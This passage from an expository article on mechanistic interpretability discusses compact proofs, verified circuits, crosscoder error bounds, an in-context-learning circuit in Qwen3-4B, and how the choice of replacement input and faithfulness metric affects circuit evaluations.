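These percentages are higher than those from path patching, but the two sets aren't comparable. The causal scrubbing scores use the signed average loss, so errors can cancel, and they cover only tokens selected because induction tends to help there. In both tests, the textbook account leaves more than half of the effect unexplained, and the results point to similar missing paths.

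### Assuming the worst

Both methods rely on sampled inputs, so an account may pass and still fail on an untested input. Gross and colleagues rule this out with compact proofs, which replace each unexplained part with the value that would hurt the model's performance most. They call this a pessimal ablation. If the model still gives the right answer, it must also do so with the part's real value.

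For the small transformers described earlier, which output the largest of four numbers, the proof of 95% accuracy considers at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ combinations of numbers instead of all 16.8 million sequences. This is enough because the head outputs a weighted average, so the model is correct on a sequence if it is correct on all the simpler sequences built from that sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one other. The proof again uses the worst case for the order of the numbers.

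Shorter proofs need stronger assumptions about how the model works. The table shows the average guarantee over all 151 models:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Use the paths, check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Check at most two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
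| Simplify the direct path, with a crude bound on the error | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lower figures measure only what the proof failed to explain.

Part of the loss comes from bounding terms separately. Suppose the direct path does the most harm when the last number is 10, and the head does the most harm when it is 50. No input can do both, so adding the two worst cases overstates the total harm. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting a term into an average, which they keep together with the matching term, and a small deviation, which they bound separately. This raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

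Small errors also grow when matrices are multiplied. The table of attention scores is nearly rank one, since its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its main directions.) Simplifying the finished table therefore causes little error. But shortening the proof requires simplifying each of the matrices that produce the table before multiplying them. Each simplification adds a small error, and since it isn't known how these errors combine, the bound has to cover the case where they reinforce each other. That bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

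Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, knowing the important paths better would not be enough to prove much about a deep model.

### Newer guarantees

Researchers can also use compact proofs to decide between rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied one-hidden-layer networks that learn to combine permutations of five items. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of such networks, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. Proofs based on the new paper's explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. For the other networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the bounds may be too loose.

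*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model. It starts from a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features, and bounds the error of this description layer by layer. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the bound after one layer and the next layer can magnify differences by at most a factor $K_l$, then

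$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l ,$$

where $\eta_l$ bounds the new error. With $K_l = 2$ and $\eta_l = 0.1$ in every layer, the bound after 12 layers is about 410, or 4,095 times the error of a single layer. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural network verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. They place a copy of a circuit beside the full network and use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. The guarantee can cover all inputs near a given one, or all the values the removed parts take on such inputs. In their tests on standard image networks, circuits found by sampling could fail after extremely small changes to the input.

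A circuit can also look minimal when it is not, because two of its parts cancel. Removing either part alone can break the circuit, while removing both changes nothing, as with the first head's two outgoing edges in the worked example.

Attribution graphs such as those in *Circuit Tracing* need another check, because their paths go through an interpretable replacement for the MLPs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested such replacements and sparse autoencoders in five open models. They swapped one word in a sentence for a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the most affected layer, the shared features made up only 27% to 70% of all the features on the two lists, depending on the model and the replacement.

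Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next token after 21% of these small edits. Ladner and Althoff therefore also proved limits on how far a replacement can differ from the part it replaces. For GPT-2, the difference tended to grow in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to reduce it lowered the proven limit by about 90%, but still only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to remain. These guarantees cover one layer at a time, because the verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model.

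*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about attention from one input to a bounded set of similar inputs. But scale is still the main obstacle. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and verified circuits work only on small models so far.

### A circuit that outdoes its model

For larger models, researchers still depend on interventions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how models with three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. The prompt lists sentences followed by labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ends with a new sentence. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

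In this account, some heads store the class of each sentence at the position of its label. Later heads, called readers, match the new sentence to the stored classes and copy the corresponding labels. A third group, called brakes, suppresses whichever label appeared last.

To test the account in Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had named, which are a small share of the model's 1,152. At the last position, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from another prompt that used the same two labels. Their figures give the following margins:

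| Heads that keep their real output | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random heads, about as many | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| No heads | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin, but the figures in the table give 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. Either way, the named heads do far better than random ones.

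The larger set includes 110 more heads, which Gao and Gao found when they tested labels that have their own meanings. Its margin is more than twice the full model's because many of the late heads outside the set lower the margin on balance, and replacing their outputs removes that effect.

A circuit that scores above the full model is better at the task, but it is not necessarily a better explanation of the model. An explanation also has to account for the full model's lower certainty. The 79 heads differ from the full model's margin by 0.28 and 0.47, while the 189 heads differ by 0.89 and 1.26. Gao and Gao call the larger circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It contains enough heads to find the right label, but it omits much of what normally lowers the model's certainty in that label.

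The test also covers only part of the account. All other positions ran normally, so the classes and labels were already stored when the replacements took effect. Gao and Gao supported the storage step with separate experiments.

They also tested routes between components. They took two prompts with different correct answers and copied the outputs of twenty readers from one to the other. This shifted the margin by 1.08, compared with 1.80 for changing the whole prompt. Holding the inputs of the late attention heads at their original values reduced the shift to 0.81, and also holding the inputs of the late MLPs reduced it to 0.39. So about a quarter of the readers' effect went through late heads, two fifths through late MLPs, and the rest more directly to the logits. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the same inputs fixed didn't reduce the effect, so the route after the readers differs between models.

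### How the replacement and the metric change the result

Gao and Gao's result depends heavily on the replacement values. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or none at all. These averages were so unlike what the late layers normally receive that the test could not distinguish good circuits from bad ones. Their first attempt at a closer match was also flawed because it mixed prompts with different label pairs, which moved some results by up to a full unit of margin.

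The replacement input also determines what a test measures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. When they disturbed the inputs to all the attention heads with random noise, this rate fell to 26.9%. When they instead gave the heads a different number, the rate stayed at 88.1%, although the model's choice of number changed a lot. The first test finds all the heads that help the model handle the prompt, including those that recognize that a number belongs there. The second finds only the heads that use the particular number. Both results are valid, but a list of important heads is hard to interpret without knowing which replacement input was used.

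The circuit found also depends on which real prompts are used. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups based on sentence structure, and the groups shared almost no edges. Models trained to have few nonzero weights also used different circuits for different sentence patterns. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the same task in countless ways.

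The overlap alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because different edges can carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying circuits. But the result shows that a circuit's success on one sentence pattern is weak evidence about another.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher also explain why scores vary so much between individual prompts. They measure unfaithfulness as the distance of the faithfulness score from its ideal value of 1. For one sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they added more edges. Such extreme values usually occur when the full model hardly responds to the change of input, because the score's denominator is then close to zero.

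Suppose the full model's preference for the right verb changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The unfaithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. For another sentence, the changes might be 0.8 and 0.5, which gives a much lower unfaithfulness of 0.375 but a larger difference of 0.3. In the experiments, too, sentences with a weak response tended to have worse scores but smaller actual differences. Ranking single prompts by faithfulness can therefore nearly reverse their ranking by how well the circuit matches the model's output.
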